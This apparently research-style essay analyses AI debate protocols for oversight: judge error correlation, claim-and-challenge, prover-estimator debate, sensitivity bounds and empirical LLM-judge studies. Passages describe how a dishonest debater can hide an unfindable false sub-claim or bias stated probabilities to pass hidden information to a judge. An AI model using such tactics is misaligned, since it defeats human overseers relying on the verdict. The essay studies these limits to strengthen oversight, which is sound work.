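Suppose that in one case out of ten, every debate leads the judge to the wrong answer, and that in the other nine the judge is right 8 times out of 9. Each debate is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of seven is now right about 90% of the time instead of 97%, and more repeats can't raise that above 90%. Gu and Xu mention a similar limit in sorting: no algorithm can reliably put a whole list in order if it can compare each pair of items only once and some comparisons come out wrong. The two limits are similar because a debate that always ends the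 same way is in effect a single comparison, even if the company runs it many times.

AI judges share many mistakes, even when they are different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". The usual formula for how many independent votes k judges are worth is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. With r at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 votes, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared mistakes.

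Those judges assessed items without hearing a debate. In a debate, a good opponent might expose some of the mistakes they share. But if the same two debaters repeat the debate before the same judge, the results could share more mistakes than the votes of nine different models do.

Mistakes shared across debates affect both threshold verdicts and ratings. If repeating a debate never changed the outcome, the company would have no reason to repeat it, and the comparison would again be one debate against seven. Bisection would also look more reliable than it was, since 91 debates that all relied on the same out-of-date page would produce a narrow range in the wrong place.

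### How much the judge has to read

The number of debates matters less if the judge reads very little in each one. In the circuit protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob disputes one gate out of a million and the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate, one is Alice's value for it, and two are the values that go into it. Bisection's seven verdicts would take 161 bits. They also prove that if the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge has to read about 20 bits, so a single verdict can't take many fewer than 23.

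This count leaves out nearly all the work, because Alice has written a million values and Bob has searched them for a mistake. The proof also puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and it assumes that the judge knows the circuit and never misreads a gate. A company that asks about the risk of deleting an index has no circuit that calculates the risk, and a human judge can't check a claim about how customers use the database the way the judge in the proof checks a gate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open whether debates between real language models become efficient in this way. Their result supports the idea that a judge can settle a large question by reading very little, but the ratio of seven to one comes from bisection, not from their theorem.

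### Stating the rating and letting an opponent attack it

Bisection might be the wrong comparison, because it is meant for an overseer who has no idea what v is, and Alice may well know v or have a good estimate. With claim and challenge, Alice states that v is between, say, 0.25% and 0.35%. Bob can accept this, or he can say that v is above 0.35% or below 0.25%. If he disputes it, they hold one debate about the end he chose. Alice loses if her range is wrong, so with perfect players and a perfect judge she does best to state the true one. The company gets a rating from at most one debate.

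The same move makes Krentel's count less of an obstacle. If somebody claims that the shortest tour has length k, an algorithm can check the claim by asking whether there is a tour of length at most k and whether there is one of length at most k − 1. If the answers are yes and no, k is correct. Two questions are enough however many digits k has. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for questions that combine several lines of evidence. One debater summarizes the evidence, and the debate is then about whether the summary is right.

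Claim and challenge also works in the circuit protocol. A circuit can check whether Alice's claimed range is right, a yes-or-no question, with only a few more gates than it needs to calculate v. The judge would read seven bits for the claim and about 23 to check it. This extension isn't part of the theorem, but it reduces the number of bits the judge reads for a rating from 161 to about 30, compared with 23 for a threshold verdict. If this were the only consideration, the company would save only about seven bits by asking just about the threshold.

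### The cost of defending a precise claim

Alice's range has to be narrow to be useful, so its ends are close to the true value. If v is 0.3%, each end of her range is 0.05 percentage points away, while the 1% threshold is 0.7 points away. Bob will dispute whichever end the judge finds harder to assess. With claim and challenge, the company runs only one debate, but the margin is small.

Bisection runs into the same difficulty in its last few steps, so the constant 80% accuracy assumed above understates how many debates it needs. Karp and Kleinberg compare noisy search to finding a new tennis player's place in a ranking. A match against a much weaker player narrows down the place a lot, but matches against players of nearly the same strength, which determine the exact place, could go either way. If a judge is right 80% of the time about 1% but only 55% of the time about 0.35%, the company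 needs about 270 debates, instead of seven, for the majority verdict about 0.35% to be right 95% of the time.

A precise claim can be hard to check even if the judge is always right about the piece of evidence at the end of the debate. Li and colleagues give an example in which Alice says that most of the published papers in a field support a certain modelling assumption. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support it. If most papers actually don't, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of catching a false claim by picking one of the 66 at random. With 11 independent tries, his chance is at least 95%. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one wrong paper would overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50.

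Now suppose the company wants a rating, and Alice says the number of supporting papers is between 63 and 69. Her evidence is the same list of 66. Four mistakes in the list could be enough to make her claim false, and they could be among the papers she counted or the ones she left out. If Bob picks one of the 99 papers at random, his chance of catching her may be as low as 4%, and he needs 73 tries to reach 95%. Checking a rating to within three papers takes nearly seven times as many tries as checking the verdict that most papers support the assumption. If Alice gave an exact number, a single mistake among the 99 papers could make it false.

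Li and his co-authors use fractional block sensitivity, ρ, to measure how easily errors in the supporting sub-claims can overturn a conclusion. Bob's chance of choosing a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument. The value of ρ is 3.9 for the claim about a majority, about 25 for the claim of 63 to 69, and 99 for an exact count. Their protocol sets a maximum for ρ, and Alice loses immediately if she exceeds it. If the maximum were 10, she could still defend the majority claim, but the narrowest rating she could defend with the same list would be 57 to 75.

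Even one threshold question can take many runs of a debate to answer, because an argument usually has several levels. If a false claim rests on a false sub-claim, which rests on another, Bob has to choose correctly at each level. With d levels, his chance of catching Alice in one run may be as low as 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 64, so he needs about 190 runs to have a 95% chance of catching her.

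A better protocol also can't avoid the extra human judgments that precision requires in this model. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgments as a black box needs a number of them that grows as ρᵈ. A protocol could do better only by using further structure in the judgments. The circuit protocol seems to avoid this growth because Bob has unlimited computing power and can find the wrong gate himself. In the debate about papers, nobody can tell Bob which paper is wrong until he has looked.

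### When the saving is real

Claim and challenge can therefore give a rating with about as much effort as a verdict when an opponent can find any mistake quickly and the judge can check it exactly. For example, Alice can state the exact number of rows in a database table, Bob can run his own count, and the judge can look up the one block of the table where their counts differ. The company may as well ask for the exact number, since it might be useful later.

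The risk of serious damage is different because Alice's estimate will combine many uncertain judgments about servers, customers and backups. A few small errors could move it from 0.3% to 0.4%, but only much larger errors would move it above 1%. One threshold debate therefore saves work here, and it saves more as the rating becomes narrower compared with the margin. If the company would accept a very rough rating, such as "between 0 and 1%", claim and challenge and the threshold debate are the same thing. If v is 0.97%, answering the threshold question also requires precision, and the saving may disappear.

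The saving also depends on how many thresholds the company has. The company can bisect a list of thresholds, just as it would a continuous range, instead of holding a separate debate for each one. Seven thresholds divide the possible values of v into eight zones, and with an error-free judge, three debates are enough to find the zone that contains v. A company with a long list of safety measures, each worth adopting above a different level of risk, can decide which to adopt this way without finding v more precisely than those decisions require.

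Bisection with seven debates about one index takes less than seven times the effort of one debate, because Alice, Bob and the judge have to learn how the servers share their work only once and can use the same logs each time. But this reuse also makes it more likely that all seven verdicts depend on the same mistake.

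## What happens when the true value lies close to the threshold?

The closer v is to t, the more evidence it takes to tell which side v is on. When v is very close to t, answering a threshold question can take more evidence than giving a rating, even with plain sampling.

Suppose the company can rehearse the deletion on copies of the database, and each rehearsal independently ends in serious damage with probability v. If v were 1%, the chance of 299 rehearsals without any damage would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if the company runs 299 rehearsals and they all go well, it can say with 95% confidence that v is below 1%. To estimate a risk of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with the same confidence, it needs about

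1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99/0.001² ≈ 38,000

rehearsals, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

But 299 rehearsals are usually enough only if v is far below 1%. If v is 0.9%, all 299 go well only 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that v is below 1%, the company needs about

n = [1.645√(t(1 − t)) + 0.84√(v(1 − v))]²/(t − v)²

rehearsals, some of which may fail. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false pass to 5% when v is exactly t, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of a correct pass. For v = 0.9%, n is about 59,000.

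| True risk v | Chance that 299 rehearsals all go well | Rehearsals for an 80% chance of showing that v is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 473 |
| 0.5% | 22% | about 2,000 |
| 0.9% | 7% | about 59,000 |
| 0.99% | 5% | about 6.1 million |

Near the threshold, the number of rehearsals grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the work.

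The verdict can take more rehearsals than the rating because a rating of 0.9%, give or take 0.1 points, doesn't reliably show that v is below 1%. With 38,000 rehearsals and v at 0.9%, the company would have only a 63% chance of showing it. A rating precise enough to settle the threshold question as reliably as the verdict would take about 59,000 rehearsals, the same number as the verdict, so asking only for the verdict saves nothing here.

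Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, studied the same problem for self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Both 275 million miles and 299 rehearsals are roughly three divided by the rate being demonstrated. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving reliability on the road would take millions or even billions of miles, and that developers would need other methods.

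### How debate theory leaves out the close cases

Theories of debate about uncertain matters usually assume that the answer isn't close. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a procedure that people could in principle follow to answer a question. The procedure's result is partly random, because people given the same evidence don't always agree. It must answer "yes" more than two-thirds of the time when the true answer is yes, and less than one-third of the time when it is no. The theory's guarantees don't cover a question on which the procedure would answer "yes" half the time.

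The further a procedure's accuracy is above 50%, the fewer runs it takes to get a reliable majority answer. If the procedure is right two-thirds of the time, the majority of 23 independent runs is right 95% of the time. If it is right only 51% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 6,800 runs.

Suppose the company designs a procedure that runs 60 rehearsals and answers "yes, v is below 1%" if they all go well. It answers yes more than two-thirds of the time if v is below about 0.67%, and less than one-third of the time if v is above about 1.8%. The theory gives no guarantee for risks in between, which include the 1% threshold itself. To shrink the uncovered range to between 0.9% and 1.1%, the procedure would need about 1,800 rehearsals. So a small margin still requires many rehearsals under the assumption of a gap, but they become part of the procedure that the debate is about.

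### Challenging a stated probability

In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice works through the procedure one step at a time. Where a step depends on human judgment, she states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it with Alice's probability to choose the answer on which later steps build. Bob can stop the debate to challenge the probability. If he does, the judge samples human answers to that question. Alice loses if her probability differs from the sample average by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise she wins. If Bob never challenges, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

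For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, she wins when close to 3/4 of the raters agree.

A smaller tolerance requires more samples. Measuring a share of about 3/4 to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 72 raters, and measuring it to within one point takes about 7,200. In the protocol, the number of samples is about 55 divided by the square of the tolerance. The tolerance depends on a number K, which describes how errors build up. If the probability of "yes" at every step shifts by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most Kε. A large K requires a small tolerance, because errors too small for Bob to challenge could otherwise add up and move the result across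 the gap.

The judge's work therefore grows as K². Even with K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600 and the judge needs about 20 million samples. The constants in the proof are loose, but an ordinary 95% estimate to within 1/600 would still take about 260,000 raters if the true share were 3/4. The theorem is valuable because the number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the procedure when K is fixed, though even one check still requires many samples.

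A narrower gap should have the same effect as a larger K. If the procedure gave "yes" 51% of the time for true claims and 49% for false ones, each rate would be about one-seventeenth as far from 50% as the theorem assumes. The tolerance would then have to shrink by about the same factor, and the sample would have to be almost 280 times as large.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can also use the tolerance to bias her stated probabilities slightly without affecting who wins. They are concerned that she could use this freedom to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Such small biases can't make the wrong verdict more likely than the right one if the procedure's answer is clear enough for the theorem to apply, but they might decide the verdict in closer cases.

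### Stable and unstable arguments

The protocol with stated probabilities requires Alice to write out a complete argument. A recursive debate is shorter, because she only has to break down the sub-claims that Bob disputes. But Alice can cheat by including a false sub-claim that neither debater can find. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do.

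*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a protocol first published in 2025. Bob only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. At the last step, a human judgment shows how far off Bob was, and Alice gets a larger reward for a larger error. If she has hidden a flaw that neither debater can find, Bob can lower all his estimates slightly, and Alice can't show that any of them is far off.

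Bob can do this to an honest argument too. Suppose Alice's conclusion holds only if 100 sub-claims are all true, and they are. Bob says that one of them is false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, but Bob's claim implies that Alice's true conclusion is false.

The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For the 100 sub-claims that all have to be true, ρ is 100. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug report that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them report this, ρ is 4. If each study then has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

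If Alice can only find unstable arguments, she loses on average even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety. It makes the protocol less useful, but an honest Bob can still beat unstable false arguments.

The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so errors can still be concentrated in the close ones. The proof's bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With 99 papers, this factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is practical only for arguments with a few sub-claims per level.

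### Checking one sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues use the same condition in a simpler protocol. The prover-estimator protocol's original definition of stability contained an error, and the corrected definition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, the measure ρ that Li and colleagues use. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a maximum for ρ.

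1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She breaks it into sub-questions and answers each one. If her answers don't support her main answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above the maximum, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-question at random, with probabilities that he has calculated from the rule and her answers.
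5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-question until they have gone down d levels.
6. The judge answers the final question. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

To find the probabilities for step 4, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as he can while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a weight of at least 1. That smallest total is ρ. He picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

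For a claim about a share, ρ has a simple formula. Let s be the share of papers that Alice says support her, and let m be the largest share at which her conclusion would still fail. If her conclusion is false, the true share is at most m, so at least s − m of all the papers must be ones that she has wrongly counted in her favour. Bob picks at random from the share s, and his chance of finding a false one is at least (s − m)/s. So

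ρ = s/(s − m).

When s is two-thirds and m is one-half, ρ is 4. With 50 of 99 papers, s is 50/99. The largest number that isn't a majority is 49, so m is 49/99 and s − m is 1/99. That makes ρ 50 and Bob's chance 1/50.

| Papers that Alice says support her, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
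| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The last column is for an argument with three equally sensitive levels. For a two-thirds majority, using the round figure of 4, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each run, so he needs about 190 runs to catch it with 95% probability. For a bare majority, his chance may be as low as 1 in 125,000, in which case he needs about 374,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, 190 runs take about 32 hours and 374,000 take about 31 working years. Random checks are then worse than reading everything, since the judge could check all 50 × 50 × 50 supporting claims with 125,000 judgments and be certain.

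A maximum for ρ therefore sets a required margin. If the maximum is 10, Alice needs at least 55 of the 99 papers, because 54 would give a ρ of 10.8.

### From papers back to risk

The margin in these examples is counted in votes, but the company cares about a related margin, the one between v and t. Suppose Alice lists ten ways the deletion could cause serious damage, and both debaters accept that none has a risk above 0.2%. Alice says that each risk is at most 0.05%, which puts v at no more than 0.5%. At least four of these claims would have to be wrong for the total to reach 1%, so ρ is 10/4, or 2.5. If she says instead that each risk is at most 0.09%, the total is at most 0.9%, and one error could raise it to 1.01%, so ρ is 10. Over three levels with the same ρ, Bob's chance of catching a lie is about 1 in 16 in the first case and 1 in 1,000 in the second.

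But the argument can be unstable even when v is tiny. Alice might argue that the index is unused because each of ten servers has stopped using it. A single wrong claim would defeat this argument, so ρ is again 10, even if the true risk is 0.01%. She needs only one stable argument to win, and she may be able to find one, for example that an engineer could rebuild the index before customers noticed.

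### What the guarantees promise

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. If Alice is honest and right, she always wins, provided she can answer the sub-questions and find an argument within the limit on ρ. If she is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run by following his instructions, whatever she tries. In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob's winning strategy instead depends on Alice's. The newer guarantee also applies to every individual question, which suits a company that wants to know about one deletion tonight.

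The lower bound that Li and his co-authors prove applies even if Bob is honest, works with the judge, and can see the entire tree of sub-claims. If the argument's sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, Bob and the judge need at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ human judgments to keep their probability of error at or below δ. For a 5% error rate (δ = 0.05) and three levels (d = 3), that is at least 58 judgments when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50.

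This lower bound assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that human judgment is a black box. Bob and the judge can ask what a person would say, but they can't inspect how the person reaches an answer and use that to predict other answers. Complexity theorists have much stronger protocols for computations whose code they can read. Li and his co-authors think it implausible that these would work for human judgment, but part of the company's question doesn't depend on judgment. Bob can read the code of a script that counts queries, and he may be able to prove it correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the less precise ones.

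### Blocking by default

When Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, the company hasn't learned that v is above 1%. If v is 0.99%, she may be unable to defend either answer. The company should record such a result as unsettled and then decide what to do about the deletion.

The simplest policy is to block unsettled cases. This puts the burden of proof on Alice and makes any errors false blocks instead of false passes. With the values used earlier, where allowing the deletion is worth 1 − 100v and blocking it is worth 0, blocking at v = 0.9% loses only 0.1. Blocking a deletion with a risk of 0.01% because Alice argued for it badly loses 0.99.

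Blocking by default also lowers the acceptable level of risk in practice. In the example with ten kinds of damage, suppose the company sets a maximum ρ of 2.5. Alice then needs an argument that survives any three errors, and she has one only if the total she claims is below about 0.57%. The company thinks it accepts risks up to 1%, but it blocks many between 0.57% and 1%. If it chose 1% by weighing benefit against harm, it is now more cautious than it meant to be.

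Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the agent proposes to close a security hole that attackers are already using, the company would have to compare the risk of the fix with the risk of leaving the hole open.

### Widening the evidence

The company could instead look for more evidence, but more of the same kind doesn't always help. More rehearsals help because chance errors average out, but more papers may not. If Alice finds 9,900 papers instead of 99, and 5,000 support her, her majority is still thin. It would take 50 errors to overturn it, which gives a ρ of 100, twice as high as before.

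Better limits on individual errors can help more. Suppose Alice still puts each of the ten risks at 0.09%, but further tests lower the upper limit on each from 0.2% to 0.12%. It then takes four errors to reach 1%, and ρ falls from 10 to 2.5, although v hasn't changed. The company can also change the proposal. If an engineer stands by and prevents nine in ten cases of damage, a risk of 0.9% falls to 0.09%, which gives the debate a comfortable margin below the threshold.

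New evidence has to be independent of the old. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. If ten monitoring reports all took their figures from one faulty counter, Alice's argument would look stable even though a single error could defeat it.

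AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one step where a single mistake ruins the whole argument. In the deletion debate, this could be the list of ten kinds of damage. If Alice has left out an eleventh, evidence about the other ten won't reveal it. Engineers can make unreliable computers reliable with error correction, and AISI asks whether anyone can prove something similar for arguments in ordinary language. For now, the company would have to check separately and directly whether the list is complete.

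### Accepting either answer

A close case may not be worth settling. If v is 0.9%, blocking the deletion loses 0.1, and if v is 1.1%, allowing it loses 0.1, while allowing it at 5% loses 4. As v approaches t, the loss from a wrong verdict shrinks in proportion to the gap between them, but the evidence needed to settle the case grows with the inverse square of that gap.

Suppose one rehearsal costs a hundred-thousandth of the gain from a successful deletion. The 59,000 rehearsals needed at v = 0.9% would then cost 0.59 of that gain, to avoid a loss of at most 0.1 of it. Rehearsals could be worth their cost only if v were more than about 0.18 percentage points from the threshold. Making each rehearsal a thousand times cheaper would reduce that distance only tenfold, to about 0.018 points. Reusing the result for a thousand identical deletions would have the same effect, because the stakes would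 be a thousand times higher.

The argument requires the company to know that v is close to t, and an unsettled debate doesn't show that, because Alice's argument may be unstable even when the true risk is 5%. A second debate with a higher threshold can limit the possible loss. If Alice can show that v is below 2%, the loss from allowing the deletion is at most 1. If v is 0.9%, about 800 rehearsals would give her an 80% chance of showing this, compared with 59,000 for the original threshold. The company could then allow the deletion if it can tolerate that loss, or block it if not.

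The argument also requires the loss to vary smoothly around t, as it does when v is the probability of a fixed harm. Suppose instead that v is the disk space that a change needs, and the server has 100 gigabytes free. At 99.9 gigabytes the change succeeds and earns 1. At 100.1 the disk fills up, the database stops and the company loses 99. A wrong verdict just above the threshold does as much damage as one far above it, so the company needs the correct verdict even when v is close to 100 gigabytes.

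The company can avoid the problem by asking about a lower level, such as whether v is below 90 gigabytes. If the verdict wrongly approves a change that needs 91, the change still fits on the disk, so mistakes in cases close to 90 do little harm. The drawback is that the company blocks changes that need between 90 and 100 gigabytes, unless it is willing to hold a more precise debate about them.

A legal limit can create the same kind of jump even when expected harm rises smoothly with the risk. A risk of 1.01% has almost the same expected harm as one of 0.99%, but if a contract or regulation sets the limit at 1%, only the higher risk is a breach, and the company could face a fine or lose its licence. A lower internal threshold helps here too. If the rule requires the company to demonstrate that the risk is below 1%, an unsettled debate doesn't satisfy the rule, and the company has to block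 the deletion however little harm is at stake.

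## Are judges more reliable with a yes-or-no question than with a rating?

A yes-or-no question saves debates, and it would be more useful to the company if it also improved the judge's thinking, but it isn't obvious that it should. Suppose a judge hears Alice and Bob argue about the index and concludes that the risk is about 0.7%. If the company asks for a rating, the judge says 0.7%, which the company sees is below 1%. If the company asks whether the risk is below 1%, the judge says yes. As long as the judge forms the same estimate either way, both questions lead to the same decisions and the same mistakes.

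The form of the question matters only if it changes how the judge reaches or reports the estimate. Asking whether the risk is over 1% may lead the debaters and the judge to concentrate on evidence that could push it over that threshold. A rating scale can add errors because judges may disagree about what 3 out of 5 means. But a judge answering yes or no can't report that a case is borderline, and two judges with almost the same estimate may give opposite answers.

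Without a direct comparison of yes-or-no questions and ratings, the evidence has to come from debates in which judges chose between two answers, and from studies of rating scales that involved no debate.

### Debates that end in a choice

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's solutions. They let the critic argue for whichever view it held, so neither side had to defend something it believed was false. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the model argued for its solution with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with computer-checkable answers.

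The judges were scored by macro-F1 because accuracy can make a judge who approves everything look reliable. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who always says "correct" is 70% accurate. The F1 score for a label combines precision (how often the judge is right when using that label) and recall (the share of cases deserving that label that receive it). Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two labels. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

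| Debater and judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

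The last two changes in macro-F1 are small enough to be due to chance. In the three pairings that improved, false passes fell while false blocks stayed about the same. The first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler instruction, mostly because that instruction improved the judge's score without a critic. Rewording the instruction could therefore have produced about half of the original gain.

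Elasky and his co-authors say debate needs two conditions to help. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that did not improve. For the correct verdicts that Elasky and his co-authors reviewed, the last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking and instead summarized what each side had said.

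Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A second independent adviser arguing for its own answer wasn't an adequate substitute for the critic, at least on the programming tasks.

The paper presents the two conditions as a hypothesis because it covers only five pairings. The pairings that improved were also the most capable ones, so general ability could explain part of the difference. Every judge answered the same yes-or-no question, so the gain came from the critic, which might improve ratings just as much. The result therefore doesn't show whether judges are more reliable with a yes-or-no question than with a rating.

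Earlier debate experiments have the same limitation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, among other tasks. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves. Its judge chose a side and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%, which is not a rating.

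Carro and colleagues compared people with AI judges. They recruited 507 people online and asked about ten topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single AI adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

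Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges without a planted belief. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Of five commercial models instructed to start with true or false beliefs, as the human participants did, two improved significantly. People gained more from debate than most AI judges did but were not more accurate. GPT-5.2 finished more than 30 points above them, although the study's deliberate mix of true and false beliefs lowered the human figure.

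The confidence scores in this study add information that a choice alone leaves out. Human verdicts were 61.3% accurate overall, but 74.0% accurate when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to only 75.0% and kept just 27.6% of the verdicts. Group decisions were 65.3% accurate when votes were weighted by confidence, compared with 62.5% for ordinary majority votes. But weighted voting was already ahead before debate, which raised accuracy by about 19 points under both methods.

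### Changing the answer scale

Studies of AI judges that mark text without a debate don't show that yes-or-no questions are more reliable overall. The best evidence for short answers concerns consistency. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 AI judges the same items under two equivalent but differently worded instructions. It measured how often a judge's answer changed, after allowing for how often it changed when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The reduction was about three times that of the next most affected task, and all the other tasks offered two possible answers.

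Part of this difference may arise because a five-point scale has more possible answers, so even a move from 3 to 4 counts as a change. But coherence still lost the most agreement when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into two groups, so the number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the difference. A judge who is wrong in the same way under both wordings also gets a perfect score on this measure.

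Yes-or-no verdicts can vary a lot even when the question's wording doesn't change. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three AI models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, three times each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with themselves across runs was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Taking the majority of three runs raised the best model's accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.6%. Independent errors would have raised it to about 89%, so most of the model's mistakes must have recurred across runs.

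How well AI judges agree with people seems to depend more on the task than on the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six AI models to score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average AI score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. But on the 0 to 5 scale, agreement ranged from 0.52 for rating chatbot answers to 0.91 for rating how similar two sentences are. They didn't test a yes-or-no scale, and they allowed fractions, so a judge could give 3.7 even on the shortest scale. They cite earlier work in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or yes-or-no ones.

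*RECITE* (2026) offers the most direct comparison, and it favours ratings. Ten experts and an AI judge assessed revised eligibility criteria, both on a scale from 0 to 4 and as acceptable or not. Their agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.69 on the scale and 0.29 on the yes-or-no question, where it also varied about three times as much.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Kappa is

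(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The version of kappa used for ratings gives partial credit for near misses, while the version used for yes-or-no answers gives none. Kappa can also be low when two judges agree most of the time. If each judge passes 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance, so if they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. The two numbers in *RECITE* don't show which format would lead to more correct decisions.

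### Many small questions

Judges agree with each other more when they answer a list of specific yes-or-no questions than when they give general ratings. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, AI judges first scored answers along a few general dimensions. The correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when they instead used a fixed checklist for each question and marked every item as met, partly met or not met. The paper attributes the increase to the fixed checklist, which made every judge look for the same things. It did not measure whether the judges also agreed more with human experts.

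Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, replaced a direct rating of a summary with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, then trained a small model on human ratings to turn the answers into a score from 1 to 5. Agreement between four AI judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96, and the scores came closer to human ratings. The trained model was essential to this. When Nguyen and Ghose used the share of "yes" answers as the score instead, the scores for coherence were less accurate than a direct rating.

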